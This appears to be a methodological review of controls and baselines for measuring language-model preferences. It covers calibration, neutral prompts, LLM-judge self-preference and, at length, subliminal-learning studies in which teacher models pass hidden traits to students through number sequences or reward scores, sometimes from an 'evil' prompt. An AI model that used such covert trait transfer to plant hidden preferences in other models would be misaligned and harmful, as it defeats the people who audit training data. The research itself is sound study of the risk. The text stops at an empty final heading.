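The ordinary versions of contextual and batch calibration changed nothing because they shift every input's log-odds by the same amount. That can move the threshold between two labels but can't change the order of the inputs. If the user's opinion raises some scores and lowers others, a single baseline can't remove its effect.

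Matton and colleagues therefore calibrated separately for each shortcut value. For the maths task, this requires three content-free inputs, one with "I think this solution is correct", one with the opposite opinion and one with an unsure opinion. The gain was small for maths, perhaps because "N/A" is not a solution anyone could think correct. For occupations it could be very large. After they fine-tuned the models on biographies that strongly linked occupation with gender, separate content-free baselines raised the score from 0.271 to 0.933, compared with 0.938 for models trained on balanced data.

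Subtracting a separate average for each gender, computed over real inputs, gave worse results on occupations than no correction, probably because gender and occupation were strongly correlated in the test set. Most biographies of one gender belonged to one occupation, so the average for that gender also contained information about the occupation, and subtracting it removed both.

The last row of the table shows a method that needs no baseline. It rewrites each input once for every shortcut value and averages the model's predictions over the copies. Matton and colleagues also tried rewriting each input to a single neutral value. In the maths task, they tried deleting the opinion and replacing it with "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct". These two versions ranked solutions about equally well (0.619 and 0.606), but both gave less accurate probabilities than averaging over all the opinions.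 Matton and colleagues prefer averaging partly because it may be impossible to identify a truly neutral value.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) learn the correction from data in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. They object that older methods aim at accuracy rather than trustworthy probabilities and need a new estimate for each task. They trained a small network to assess a model's confidence from its record on the examples in the prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 12.2% to 4.5%. But the network needs data on which of the model's earlier predictions were correct, and a question about favourite colours has no correct answer.

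### Neutral text can shift the result

Researchers often use a neutral passage as the baseline for a persuasive one. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested the effects of such passages on five open models, which chose between two options in housing, energy or working arrangements. They placed a Reddit opinion for one side, a Reddit opinion for the other, a neutral passage or nothing before each question.

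In the questions about work, adding neutral text raised the preference for remote work by 7.87 percentage points. Opinions favouring remote work therefore looked more persuasive when the baseline was no text than when it was the neutral passage, and opinions favouring the office looked less persuasive. Neither kind of opinion had an effect clearly different from zero when compared with a neutral passage on the same topic.

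The difference between the two opinions was 27.83 points whichever baseline the researchers used, because the baseline cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other. When a study can test opposite influences, comparing them directly keeps the result from depending on the baseline, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each influence.

Unrelated text can bias a baseline too. Passages about everyday activities made all five models more willing to accept false claims about wind energy, by about 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. Mentioning an option can also make it more probable. In a shopping task, a favourable review of the inferior product raised its probability by 19 points, and a critical review raised it by 17. A baseline prompt that names the target to disclaim any interest in it may therefore make the target more probable.

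The wording of the question matters too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured preferences among numbers, names and cities with many different prompts, and concluded that the choice of prompt can activate or suppress each preference. For instance, prompts with decisive or judgmental words produced a stronger preference for the first option than prompts with aesthetic or psychological words. If the test prompt asks the model to "choose" and the baseline asks what it "likes", subtracting the baseline will leave the effect of this difference in wording in the result.

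### Stating indifference

A researcher could tell the model to be neutral instead of looking for a neutral prompt. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that play the part of a user. For example, the prompt describes the user's attitude to risk, and the model picks a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. Risk has nothing to do with the colour of a phone case, so changing the user from cautious to adventurous shouldn't change the choice.

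The comparison used three kinds of prompt. The first did not mention the user's taste in colours, the second included a preference ("strongly prefers muted, understated finishes"), and the third described the user as indifferent. With the indifferent user, a model passed if its probabilities stayed roughly the same when the attitude to risk changed, even if they were not evenly split. A shift of more than 15 percentage points counted as a failure.

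Five open models were tested on 477 invented situations, called test worlds, constructed so that the described attitude has no bearing on the side choice. Under stated indifference, the choice shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of the worlds, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 3.6% under a stated direction. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. On 160 separately written questions, 51% to 81% shifted under stated indifference, compared with at most one in 320 comparisons under a stated direction.

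The statement of indifference also almost never changed the direction of the effect. In the test worlds, the choice shifted both with and without the statement in 1,240 cases, and in 1,237 of those it shifted the same way.

Associating adventurousness with vivid colours can distort a measurement, even if it may be reasonable to pick a vivid phone case for an adventurous person with no taste in colours. In an experiment on simulated investments, models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the user was indifferent to colour and that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid label, the models chose it 95.0 percentage points more often for adventurous users than for cautious ones. When the labels were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points, so an irrelevant label changed the measured effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points.

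That figure is an average over five models. Three of them showed a large distortion, and the other two showed almost none or a slight one in the opposite direction. Averaging over both arrangements of the labels didn't fully correct the estimate, which on four models stayed below 90% of the effect measured without colours, so it is safer to leave such cues out.

Asking the model whether it has understood the instruction is a poor check. Two of the models with large distortions reported the user's indifference to colour with at least 97% accuracy. In 515 of 800 evaluations on the separately written questions, the model's report was at least 90% accurate, but its choice still shifted by more than 15 points.

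Ren and colleagues traced the failure to the point where the model compares the options. Blocking the connections it uses there to draw on the description of the user's risk attitude reduced the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%. It also weakened the intended effect of risk attitude on risky choices, because both effects use the same connections. A stated direction works by outweighing the association. On the colour questions, it added between 6.2 and 37.1 nats to the option it favoured, and the shift due to risk attitude shrank to between 0.09 and 0.72 nats, compared with between 2.95 and 9.85 nats under stated indifference. Rewording the statement of indifference, limiting its scope or adding a detailed life story for the user didn't reliably help.

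A researcher who wants a stable baseline could give the user in the prompt a definite taste, but the baseline would then have a preference of its own. Stating that the user is indifferent avoids this problem but often has little effect. Either way, the researcher needs to measure the side preference under every condition instead of assuming the prompt has fixed it.

### Several neutral system prompts

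In their work on subliminal learning, Liu and colleagues average over several baselines. For a request *p* and a response *r*, they compare the log-probability of the response under a biased system prompt with its average log-probability under *K* neutral ones:

G(p, r) = log P(r | s_biased, p) − (1/K) Σ log P(r | s_k, p)

Any effect that the biased prompt shares with every neutral prompt cancels, and the result doesn't depend on just one neutral wording. One unusual neutral prompt can still have a large influence, though, because the formula averages log-probabilities. Suppose three neutral prompts give a response a probability of 10% and a fourth gives it 0.001%. Including the fourth lowers the average log-probability from −2.3 to −4.6, which adds 2.3 nats to the gap between the biased and neutral prompts.

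Prompts described as "neutral" need to be checked for preferences of their own. In the main owl comparisons, the biased prompt begins "You love owls", and the four neutral prompts express the same love for cats, dogs, tigers and whales. These control well for the form of the prompt, because the general effect of declaring love for an animal cancels out. But the gap then doesn't measure the effect of the owl prompt compared with no instruction. For a prompt that tells the model to be evil, the four neutral prompts include "You are a helpful, harmless, and honest assistant" and one that puts user safety first. These lean the opposite way, so they may enlarge the gap, as a control group with the opposite stereotype does.

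Some models use a default system prompt when none is given. The default for the Qwen model in these experiments describes it as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judging model scores five number sequences under a biased prompt and a single neutral prompt, and the difference between the two scores determines which sequence counts as preferred. The control condition uses the neutral prompt for both scores, so every difference is zero, and the researchers had to select sequences by their neutral scores instead. The control therefore differs from the test in the selection rule as well as in the bias. Using two different neutral prompts in the control would have let the researchers keep the same rule.

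### Why the average gap cannot be negative

Liu and colleagues prove that the average of *G* is never negative for responses that the same model wrote under the biased prompt. Write P_b(r) for the probability of a response under the biased prompt and P_k(r) for its probability under neutral prompt *k*. A response turns up with probability P_b(r), so the average gap is:

average G = Σ_r P_b(r) [log P_b(r) − (1/K) Σ_k log P_k(r)]

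Moving the average over neutral prompts to the front gives:

average G = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_r P_b(r) log [P_b(r) / P_k(r)]

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P_b from P_k, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can't be negative because log *x* is never greater than *x* − 1. With *x* = P_k(r)/P_b(r), this means the negative of the divergence is at most Σ P_k(r) − Σ P_b(r), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if every response has the same probability under both prompts.

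For example, with two possible responses and one neutral prompt, the response probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4 under the biased prompt and 0.5 each under the neutral prompt. The gap is then log(0.6/0.5) = +0.182 nats for the first response and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 nats for the second.

| Source of the responses | Calculation | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased prompt | 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 | +0.020 |
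| Neutral prompt | 0.5 × 0.182 − 0.5 × 0.223 | −0.020 |

Both rows use the same prompts, model and two gaps, so the sign of the average depends only on which prompt produced the responses. The calculation is also not specific to owls. An instruction to write shorter lists or use more semicolons would also give a positive average on the responses it produced. A positive average on such responses therefore shows only that the prompt changed the output.

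Subtracting one row from the other doesn't help. The difference is +0.041 nats. With a single neutral prompt that also produced the neutral responses, this difference is the sum of two divergences, so it can't be negative either. With several neutral prompts, it can be positive or negative.

The guarantee disappears if the scoring prompt isn't the one that produced the text. For responses written under prompt *b* but scored with another prompt *a*, Liu and colleagues derive:

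average G = (1/K) Σ_k KL(P_b ‖ P_k) − KL(P_b ‖ P_a)

Here KL stands for the divergence. The result is positive only if prompt *a* is closer to the source of the text than the neutral prompts are on average. A test with a differently worded owl prompt could therefore have failed. When Liu and colleagues ran this test, sequences from the owl-loving teacher still had a higher average gap than sequences from a neutral one, though the difference was smaller and more sensitive to wording than for the evil prompt. This is better evidence that the numbers reflect a love of owls and not just one sentence. Scoring a fixed answer, such as the word "owl", under both prompts can also give either a positive or a negative result.

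A positive gap doesn't guarantee that a student trained on the text will pick up the preference. Liu and colleagues had owl-loving teachers write five kinds of text. For each kind, they kept the 10,000 examples with the largest gaps and trained students on them. Before training, the model named owls in 1.13% of its answers.

| Training text | Average gap per token (nats) | Owl answers after training |
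| --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up symbols in JSON format | +0.117 | 9.43% |
| Made-up symbols in CSV format | +0.107 | 3.94% |
| Python expressions | +0.144 | 0.67% |
| Real code | +0.012 | 0.42% |
| Solutions to maths problems | +0.002 | 18.71% |

The text with the largest gap made owls less popular, and the text with the smallest gap had the strongest effect. The maths figure is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs.

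Differences between individual responses can be more informative than the average. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, sorted them by owl gap into six equal groups, and trained a Qwen student on each group. The students trained on the top two groups named owls in 15.7% and 16.3% of their answers, and no other student exceeded 0.8%. The pattern was much weaker in Llama, where only the top group stood out, at 8.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

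## Choosing the control model when training is the suspected cause

Fine-tuning changes many of a model's probabilities, including some that have nothing to do with the content of the training data. A tuned model might give "emerald" more probability because the data favoured emerald, or only because the model now tends to reply with a single word. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare the tuned model with a second trained model that differs from it as little as possible. Comparing it with the base model isn't enough, because the base model has had none of this training.

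| Control model | What it cancels | What can stay in | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model before training | Whatever the model already favoured | Every side effect of the training | None |
| A control run on unbiased data | Also the side effects of training on this kind of data | Effects of teaching any trait at all | Unbiased data and another run |
| A run taught a different trait | Also the effects that all such traits share | Mere association with the target, and the other trait's effects | Another biased dataset and run |
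| A run taught the opposite attitude to the same thing | Also the effect of bringing the thing up | The difference in attitude, which may come from either run | Another biased dataset and run |

Controls further down the table rule out more alternative explanations, so the remaining gap supports a narrower claim. A comparison with the base model is enough to find out whether users will see more emerald than before, but attributing the increase to a particular dataset requires at least a control run.

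### Drift under unbiased training

The base model would also serve that second purpose if unbiased training did not change preferences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) checked this with five open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teacher models told to love an animal wrote number sequences or step-by-step solutions to maths problems to train student models, and teachers without that instruction wrote the same kinds of data for the control runs. At fixed points during training, the researchers measured the probability that the student would open its reply with the animal's name, averaged over 50 questions.

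In the control runs, too, some probabilities rose, some fell, and some spiked and then came back. Probabilities fluctuated more for animals that the model already favoured. The correlation between an animal's starting probability and the standard deviation of its probability during training was 0.83 for the maths data and 0.87 for the numbers. Each extra 10 percentage points of starting probability went with about 0.7 points more fluctuation for the maths data and 0.14 points more for the numbers.

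Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the same change in nats moves a probability of 20% by more percentage points than it moves a probability of 1%. Many studies report changes in percentage points, so a popular animal can seem to gain from training that had nothing to do with that animal.

The control run matters more when the effect is small. With the maths data, Gemma students gained an average of 13.3 points on the taught animal, while Gemma's control runs changed by less than 0.1, so using the base model as the control would have given nearly the same result. Qwen2.5-3B students gained 1.0 point while the control runs lost 0.75, and each change was smaller than its margin of error. These averages over several animals can hide drift in individual animals, because the drift has no consistent direction. Yanagisawa and colleagues therefore advise comparing each trait with the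 same trait throughout the control run, rather than only at the end of training.

The same comparison helps in judging their remedy, liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from the base model during the first pass through the data and then gradually relaxes the penalty. It cut the average gain from 3.0 points to 0.2 with numbers and from 3.3 to 0.9 with maths, and the students still learned most of the maths. The control runs averaged 0.03 and −0.17 points, so the remedy removed nearly all of the effect with numbers but not with maths, where Gemma students still gained 4.1 points.

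### Matching the control run

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, took unusual care to match the control run to the tested one. Using models that accept images as well as text, they trained a teacher on 2,000 pairs of animal photos to always choose one animal, such as the panda. The control teacher was trained on the same pairs and questions, but its labels picked the panda exactly half the time.

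Both teachers then did an unrelated task, in which they counted the shapes in a picture and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept only pictures for which both teachers had given a valid answer, and trained one student on each teacher's numbers. The two students therefore saw the same 8,000 pictures and prompts, and only the numbers differed.

In a test with six photos, one of each animal, the biased student chose the panda 40.42% of the time. Guessing would give 16.7%, so someone without a control run might report a preference of nearly 24 points. The control student chose the panda 30.50% of the time, so the difference between the students was 9.92 points (95% interval 7.83 to 12.08). The interval appears to cover variation among test questions, not among training runs. When the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always writing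 the most probable one, the difference was only 1.58 points.

A control run is especially useful for measures that have no natural zero. Hatami and colleagues also asked the models to explain their choices, and measured how many words each student's explanation shared with the biased teacher's. Any two explanations of the same picture share some words. The researchers removed the animals' names and compared explanations in the 334 cases where all three models had chosen the same picture. The biased student scored 14.5 on a 100-point overlap scale, and the control student scored 8.8.

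### A rise over both

*Subliminal Steering* biases the teacher with a steering vector instead of a system prompt, and counts an effect only if the student shows a rise over both the base model and a control run. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the teacher's internal activations while it generates text, to make a chosen answer more likely. The study covers nine animals and eight phrases, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". The students almost never produced the phrases, but they gave them more probability than either control model did. Students whose teachers had an ordinary system prompt did not show this increase in probability.

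The running example shows why one comparison isn't enough. Suppose the company trains a control model on similar text that has no suspected leaning towards emerald. All figures are in nats.

| Answer | Base model | Control run | Tuned model | Tuned minus base | Tuned minus control run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blue | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| green | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.6 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
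| emerald | −7.0 | −6.2 | −5.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| crimson | −6.5 | −5.9 | −6.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Crimson rose compared with the base model but fell compared with the control run. Training on this kind of text evidently makes rare shades more probable, and the suspect data made that increase smaller for crimson. Emerald rose compared with both, but it also rose by 0.8 nats in the control run, so two thirds of its rise over the base model would have happened without the suspect data. The suspect data made emerald about 1.5 times as probable, not 3.3 times as the comparison with the base model suggests.

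The next table gives emerald's gain relative to each of the other colours.

| Control answer | Gain over the base model | Same gain in the control run | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blue | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| green | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| crimson | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

The last column compares the tuned model directly with the control run, because the base model's figures cancel. The sign has changed for the comparison with green. The suspect data raised green more than emerald, which counts against the claim that it favoured emerald in particular. Emerald's gain against crimson remains large, but half of it comes from crimson's fall. A single control run isn't enough to tell whether 0.4 nats is more than the usual difference between two runs with different random seeds, so the company should train several tuned models and several control runs.

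### Teaching the control a different trait

A rise over both the base model and the control run can still be unrelated to the particular trait, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* shows. The researchers trained students on numbers from teachers told to love crimson, teal or purple, then used each student to process the prompts for an image generator. They chose prompts that often produced the teacher's colour anyway, such as "A rose.", and measured how much of each picture that colour filled.

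| Model processing the prompt | Share of the picture in the colour |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 43.8% |
| Student taught this colour | 47.6% |
| Control student, taught no trait | 42.7% |
| Students taught one of the other two colours | 47.8% |

The students taught to love the colour did better than the original model and the control student, but students taught to love a different colour did just as well. Teaching a student to love any colour therefore seems to have been enough to improve its results.

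The same study tested how well each control reveals what a student had learned. For each of 30 students, the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much their log-probability had risen over a reference model. With the base model as the reference, the taught trait ranked first for 5 students, largely because related answers gained more, such as "hawk" when the trait was eagle. With a control student as the reference, the trait ranked first for only 1 student, although its average rank improved slightly, from 4.3 to 3.8. With students taught other traits of the same kind as the reference, it ranked first for 17, with an average rank of 1.8. Much of what hid the trait was therefore common to students that had learned any trait, and comparing with the base model or the control student could not remove it.

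Control students were still useful for finding what caused a shift in students' internal representations. After training on a biased teacher's numbers, students' representations of unrelated pictures moved towards their representations of pictures of the trait, by an average of 5.4% of the distance for animals and colours. The average for control students was −0.1%, which rules out number training in general as the cause.

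### Forty-eight paired experiments

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) bases its whole design on pairs of runs with different traits. In reinforcement learning, a student model writes text, a judging model scores it, and training makes the high-scoring text more likely. The student learns only from its own writing and the scores. The paper uses a standard method called group relative policy optimisation. The student makes eight attempts at each prompt, and each attempt's score counts only relative to the other seven.

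Each judge was a copy of the student's own base model, which Kim and Choi gave a favourite animal, either with a system prompt ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning. The students wrote lists of invented words or of numbers with two decimal places, under rules that excluded the animals' names. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge gave it. Two students (small Llama and Qwen models), two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, or cells. Kim and Choi dropped two cells before applying any judge, because the untrained Qwen model too rarely wrote a valid list.

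Within a cell, every run has a twin with the same starting weights and prompts, but with a judge that prefers the other animal. Let *B* be a student's preference gap between the two names, averaged over 40 questions. With *T* for the run whose judge prefers the first animal and *E* for its twin, transfer is:

S = ½ [(B_T after − B_T before) − (B_E after − B_E before)]

This is half a difference of differences. Suppose training changes both students' gaps by a shared amount *c*, and the judges' preferences add *s* to one gap and subtract *s* from the other. The gaps then change by *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, and half the difference between these changes is *s*.

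The table shows three cells, all with system-prompt judges and averaged over eight pairs of runs. Positive numbers indicate movement towards the first animal, in nats.

| Student, list and animals | Change in T run | Change in E run | Shared movement | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, numbers, elephant–tiger | +0.789 | +0.875 | +0.832 | −0.043 |
| Llama, numbers, sloth–lemur | −0.595 | −0.772 | −0.683 | +0.089 |
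| Qwen, invented words, warbler–slug | +0.109 | −0.028 | +0.041 | +0.068 |

Compared with the base model, the student with the elephant-loving judge became 2.2 times as likely to say "elephant" relative to "tiger". With the base model as the only control, the judge would seem to have caused this shift, but the student with the tiger-loving judge moved even further towards elephants. In the sloth–lemur cell, the student with the sloth-loving judge moved away from sloths relative to the base model, yet ended up closer to them than its twin was. Across the cells, the spread of the shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times the trait signal. Kim and Choi attribute this movement to factors such as learning the list format and drifting towards typical outputs.

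They found transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in twenty such findings should be false. They also count an eighteenth cell that narrowly missed this threshold. All 18 went in the judge's direction, and six used only numbers. In the other 28 cells, 8 to 28 pairs of runs weren't enough to detect any transfer, which doesn't show that it was absent.

Thirty-five cells got extra pairs after the first eight, and the unequal numbers of runs could be a problem, so Kim and Choi tested the extra pairs alone. Only 11 of the 35 cells passed, but the estimate was positive in 27, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the first batch.

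The effects are small, with transfer averaging 0.035 nats across the 18 cells. Doubling this to undo the half in the formula gives 0.07, and *e*^0.07 is about 1.07, so the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between twins. If one student gave both names equal probability, its twin would split them about 52 to 48. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells, the choice of animal moved with the judge in two, by less than one percentage point. Neither change was significant after correcting for twelve tests.

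In a more direct test of the cause, the researchers scored every list in two cells with both judges and gave both twins the average score, which removed only the difference between the judges. Transfer fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other, while the students moved about as far from their starting point as before. The difference between the judges therefore caused the transfer, even though it was only a few percent of the variation in the scores. With judges built on other models, no cell showed reliable transfer.

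#### Which name moved, and in which form

A paired design can't show which of the two traits produced the gap. Kim and Choi checked by scoring all twelve animals' names in some of the students. In one warbler–slug cell, "warbler" was the only name that rose in the warbler student relative to its twin. In an elephant–tiger cell, "tiger" had fallen relative to the ten names outside the pair and "elephant" had not moved clearly, so "the student came to like elephants" would describe that result poorly. Pairing similar animals can also hide part of the effect, because related traits tend to rise together and the shared rise cancels in the comparison.

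A shift can also appear in one form of a name but not another. In the Llama warbler–slug cell with numbers and a system-prompt judge, the gap moved 0.181 nats towards "Warbler" for the capitalised singular and 0.171 nats away from it for the plural. The matching sloth–lemur cell had about three times as much transfer on the same number of runs, but the capitalised singular did not clearly move and the lower-case form moved 0.306 nats the wrong way. Direct answers usually begin with the capitalised singular, which may be why the choice of animal shifted slightly in the warbler–slug cell but not in the sloth–lemur cell.

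### Reversed runs

Instead of training the control on a different trait, researchers can train it on the same preference data with the labels reversed. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* uses a judge that loves an animal to decide which number sequences count as preferred. One student was trained on the judge's labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carry the judge's love of cats, the normal student should score higher than the control run on preference for cats, and the swapped student should score lower. The table gives the results for the study's most effective training method, on the study's own preference scale.

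| Animal | Normal minus control run | Swapped minus control run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 |

The effects have the expected signs. For cats, the total difference between the normal and swapped students is 13.34, but more than half comes from the swapped student, so reporting only the total would greatly overstate the effect of the normal labels.

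The swapped run was most useful when the method failed. In one variant, the judge compared two sequences and its written answer decided the label. The normal student gave "cat" a higher probability than the control student on 82% of the test questions, which would look like successful transfer if the swapped student hadn't done the same on 100%. The direction of the labels therefore can't explain why both students scored above the control. The control run itself may have caused the difference.

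*Subliminal Steering* uses a similar check, subtracting the steering vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it. The students' activations then generally shifted in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain as a side effect of training on numbers.

Kim and Choi also paired judges with opposite traits, such as one that loves being harsh and one that loves being gentle. Of twelve cells with 40 pairs of runs each, six showed transfer at the end of training, but in two of those six, the student shifted away from the judge's trait. A paired design can therefore show that the judge's trait made a difference without showing that the student adopted it.

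### Love, hate and mere mention

The prompt "You love owls" instructs a teacher to like owls, but it also puts the word "owls" before every answer, so a student might pick up only the topic. To separate the two effects, researchers replace "love" with "hate", or use a neutral prompt such as "You have read about owls". If the student's gap stays the same, it reflects an association with owls rather than a preference for them. In the running example, the matching control would be a training run on text that mentions emerald just as often but disparages it.

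*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compares teacher models told to love, think about or hate a trait. The students' representations of unrelated pictures shifted by about the same amount in all three cases. The students' written answers depended on the trait.

| Attitude of the teacher | Names owl as favourite | Names crimson as favourite | Names cat as an animal it loves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
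| Love | 9% | 65% | 42% |
| Hate | 0% | 3% | 39% |

The attitude clearly passed to the students for crimson but seemingly not for cats, since the original model named a cat only 8% of the time. The choice of measure also matters. On questions about favourites, even students of teachers that hated owls or crimson gave the trait a log-probability 1.6 to 3.7 nats higher than the base model did. Someone using log-probabilities with the base model as the control would conclude that these students had learned to like owls or crimson.

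Generated pictures gave a similar result. Students of both cat-loving and cat-hating teachers produced more cat pictures, but the increase was smaller with cat-hating teachers. On prompts about a loved animal, the share of cat pictures rose by 16.5 percentage points for students of cat-loving teachers and 7.8 for students of cat-hating teachers. On prompts about a hated animal, it rose by 25.2 and 15.1 points, respectively.

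The attitude did affect the students' weights. When the researchers searched for the English words that best matched each student's weight changes, "disgusting" came first for all 19 students of hating teachers and for none of the students of loving or neutral ones. The 19 students had learned something negative, but it often didn't affect their answers about the animal.

Kim and Choi retrained six of their cells with judges told either that they hated the animal or only that they had read about it. Transfer was reliable in five cells with "love", three with "hate" and two with the neutral mention. In the three "hate" cells, the student moved towards the animal its judge was told to hate. The table shows the four cells in which "hate" or the neutral mention did clearly worse than "love".

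| Student, list and animals | Love | Hate | Neutral mention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, invented words, warbler–slug | +0.023 | +0.002 | +0.021 |
| Llama, numbers, sloth–lemur | +0.089 | +0.016 | +0.026 |
| Qwen, invented words, otter–beaver | +0.038 | +0.053 | +0.002 |
| Qwen, numbers, shrew–cuttlefish | +0.021 | +0.009 | −0.006 |

The results don't follow a single pattern. For warblers and slugs, a neutral mention did as well as love, which suggests association. For otters and beavers, hate did at least as well as love and the neutral mention had no effect, so a strong attitude may have been necessary, whether love or hate. Love clearly beat both hate and the neutral mention only in the sloth–lemur cell.

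Swapping "love" for "hate" changes a word, and words have their own effects. A stricter control uses the same words for both judges, telling one "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." With these prompts, the difference between the judges' scores fell to a fifth or less of its former size, relative to the variation between rewordings of one prompt. Transfer averaged +0.018 nats over two cells (p = 0.057), so an effect of attitude alone is possible but unproven.

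Kim and Choi applied the same idea to fine-tuned judges, training them on comparisons that named both animals in the same words with only the preference reversed. The judges learned the preference and applied it to new comparisons, but their students did not pick it up. Transfer averaged −0.017 over three cells, compared with about +0.023 for the original judges on the same seeds. The two sets of training data also differed in structure, so wording may not fully explain the difference. Even so, these judges did not pass on a preference they had learned, while some judges told to hate an animal moved their students towards it.

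## Choosing the comparison response when a model judges its own work

Developers often use language models as judges, to rank other models or to supply scores for training. A judge typically sees a question and two anonymous responses, and votes for the better one. If it votes for its own responses more often than they deserve, the ranking is wrong. Researchers have tested for this self-preference with four successive controls, and their estimates of it have changed a good deal.

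An invented example with four questions shows how. A judge compares its own response with an opponent's, and its vote is the probability it gives to its own. The last column gives the judge's vote when a third model's response, called the comparison response, replaces the judge's own and the opponent's stays the same. Only the final control uses this column.

| Question | Better response | Vote for own response | Vote for comparison response |
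| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Judge's | 0.90 | |
| 2 | Opponent's | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Opponent's | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Opponent's | 0.40 | 0.30 |

### Three earlier controls

The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer, which averages 60% here. That is 10 points above an even split, but a good model should win more than half of its comparisons. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their answers with those of seven other models, using maths, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers. The more accurate a model was, the more often it picked its own answer, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. This preference was mostly justified. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time.

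The second control subtracts the true win rate. The invented judge picked itself in 60% of comparisons but had the better answer in only 25%, so its gap is 35 points. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimated the true rate by combining the verdicts of three other models. These verdicts matched those of human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked itself over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the three models picked it 54.5% of the time. It therefore underrated itself by 2.2 points, although the 52.3% alone would suggest a slight preference for itself.

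Subtracting the win rate a judge deserves from the rate at which it picks its own responses still doesn't separate bias from poor judgement. A judge that votes at random picks its own response half the time. If it deserves to win 10% of its comparisons, the gap is +40 points, and if it deserves to win 90%, the gap is −40. Weak models tend to lose and to judge badly, so they will seem to favour themselves.

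The third control keeps only the comparisons that the judge should have lost. In the invented case, these are questions 2 to 4, where the average vote is 50%. Chen, Wei and colleagues measure how often the judge still picks its own answer in these comparisons, and call this rate its "harmful self-preference propensity". For Qwen2.5-72B it was 86% on the maths test and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, although overall the model picked its own answer only 55% and 52% of the time.

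The judge is also least reliable in these cases. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Chen, Wei and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. The 86% therefore needs its own control.

### The evaluator quality baseline

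Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied one. They start by splitting the gap from the second control into two parts. Let *A* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's response is better, *M* its average vote for itself in those comparisons, and *U* its average vote for itself in the rest. The overall vote for itself is *A* × *M* + (1 − *A*) × *U*, and subtracting *A* gives:

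bias = (1 − *A*) × *U* − *A* × (1 − *M*)

The first product, unearned credit, is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own worse response. The second, unrecognised merit, is the share in which it rejects its own better response. In the invented case, *A* is 0.25, *M* is 0.90 and *U* is 0.50, so the bias is 0.375 − 0.025 = 0.35, as before.

The two parts can cancel out. A judge with *A* = 0.5, *M* = 0.6 and *U* = 0.4 has a bias of zero but gives 40% of its vote to the worse response every time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *U*, as the third control does, and ask how much of it depends on who wrote the response.

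For each question the judge should have lost, they look for other models whose responses also lost to the same opponent. The judge then votes again with one of these in place of its own response. This is outcome matching, and it works question by question, so the models don't need to be equally capable overall. If several responses qualify, the researchers average the votes. With *s* for the judge's vote, the difference on question *x* is:

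*d*(*x*) = *s*(own response, *x*) − *s*(comparison response, *x*)

The average of *d* is the self-preference that remains after subtracting what the authors call the evaluator quality baseline. In the invented case, the differences are 0.05, 0 and 0.10, and their average is 0.05. The judge gives its own losing responses 50% of its vote and other models' losing responses 45%, so only 5 percentage points can be due to authorship.

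A paired t-test checks whether such an average could be luck:

t = average of *d* / (standard deviation of *d* / √*n*)

Here the standard deviation is 0.05 and *n* is 3, so t is 0.05 / 0.029, or about 1.7. A judge with no self-preference would produce a t at least this high about 11% of the time, so three questions are too few to tell whether this judge prefers its own work. Pairing the votes still makes the test more sensitive, because a question that confuses the judge raises or lowers both votes.

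### Four studies repeated

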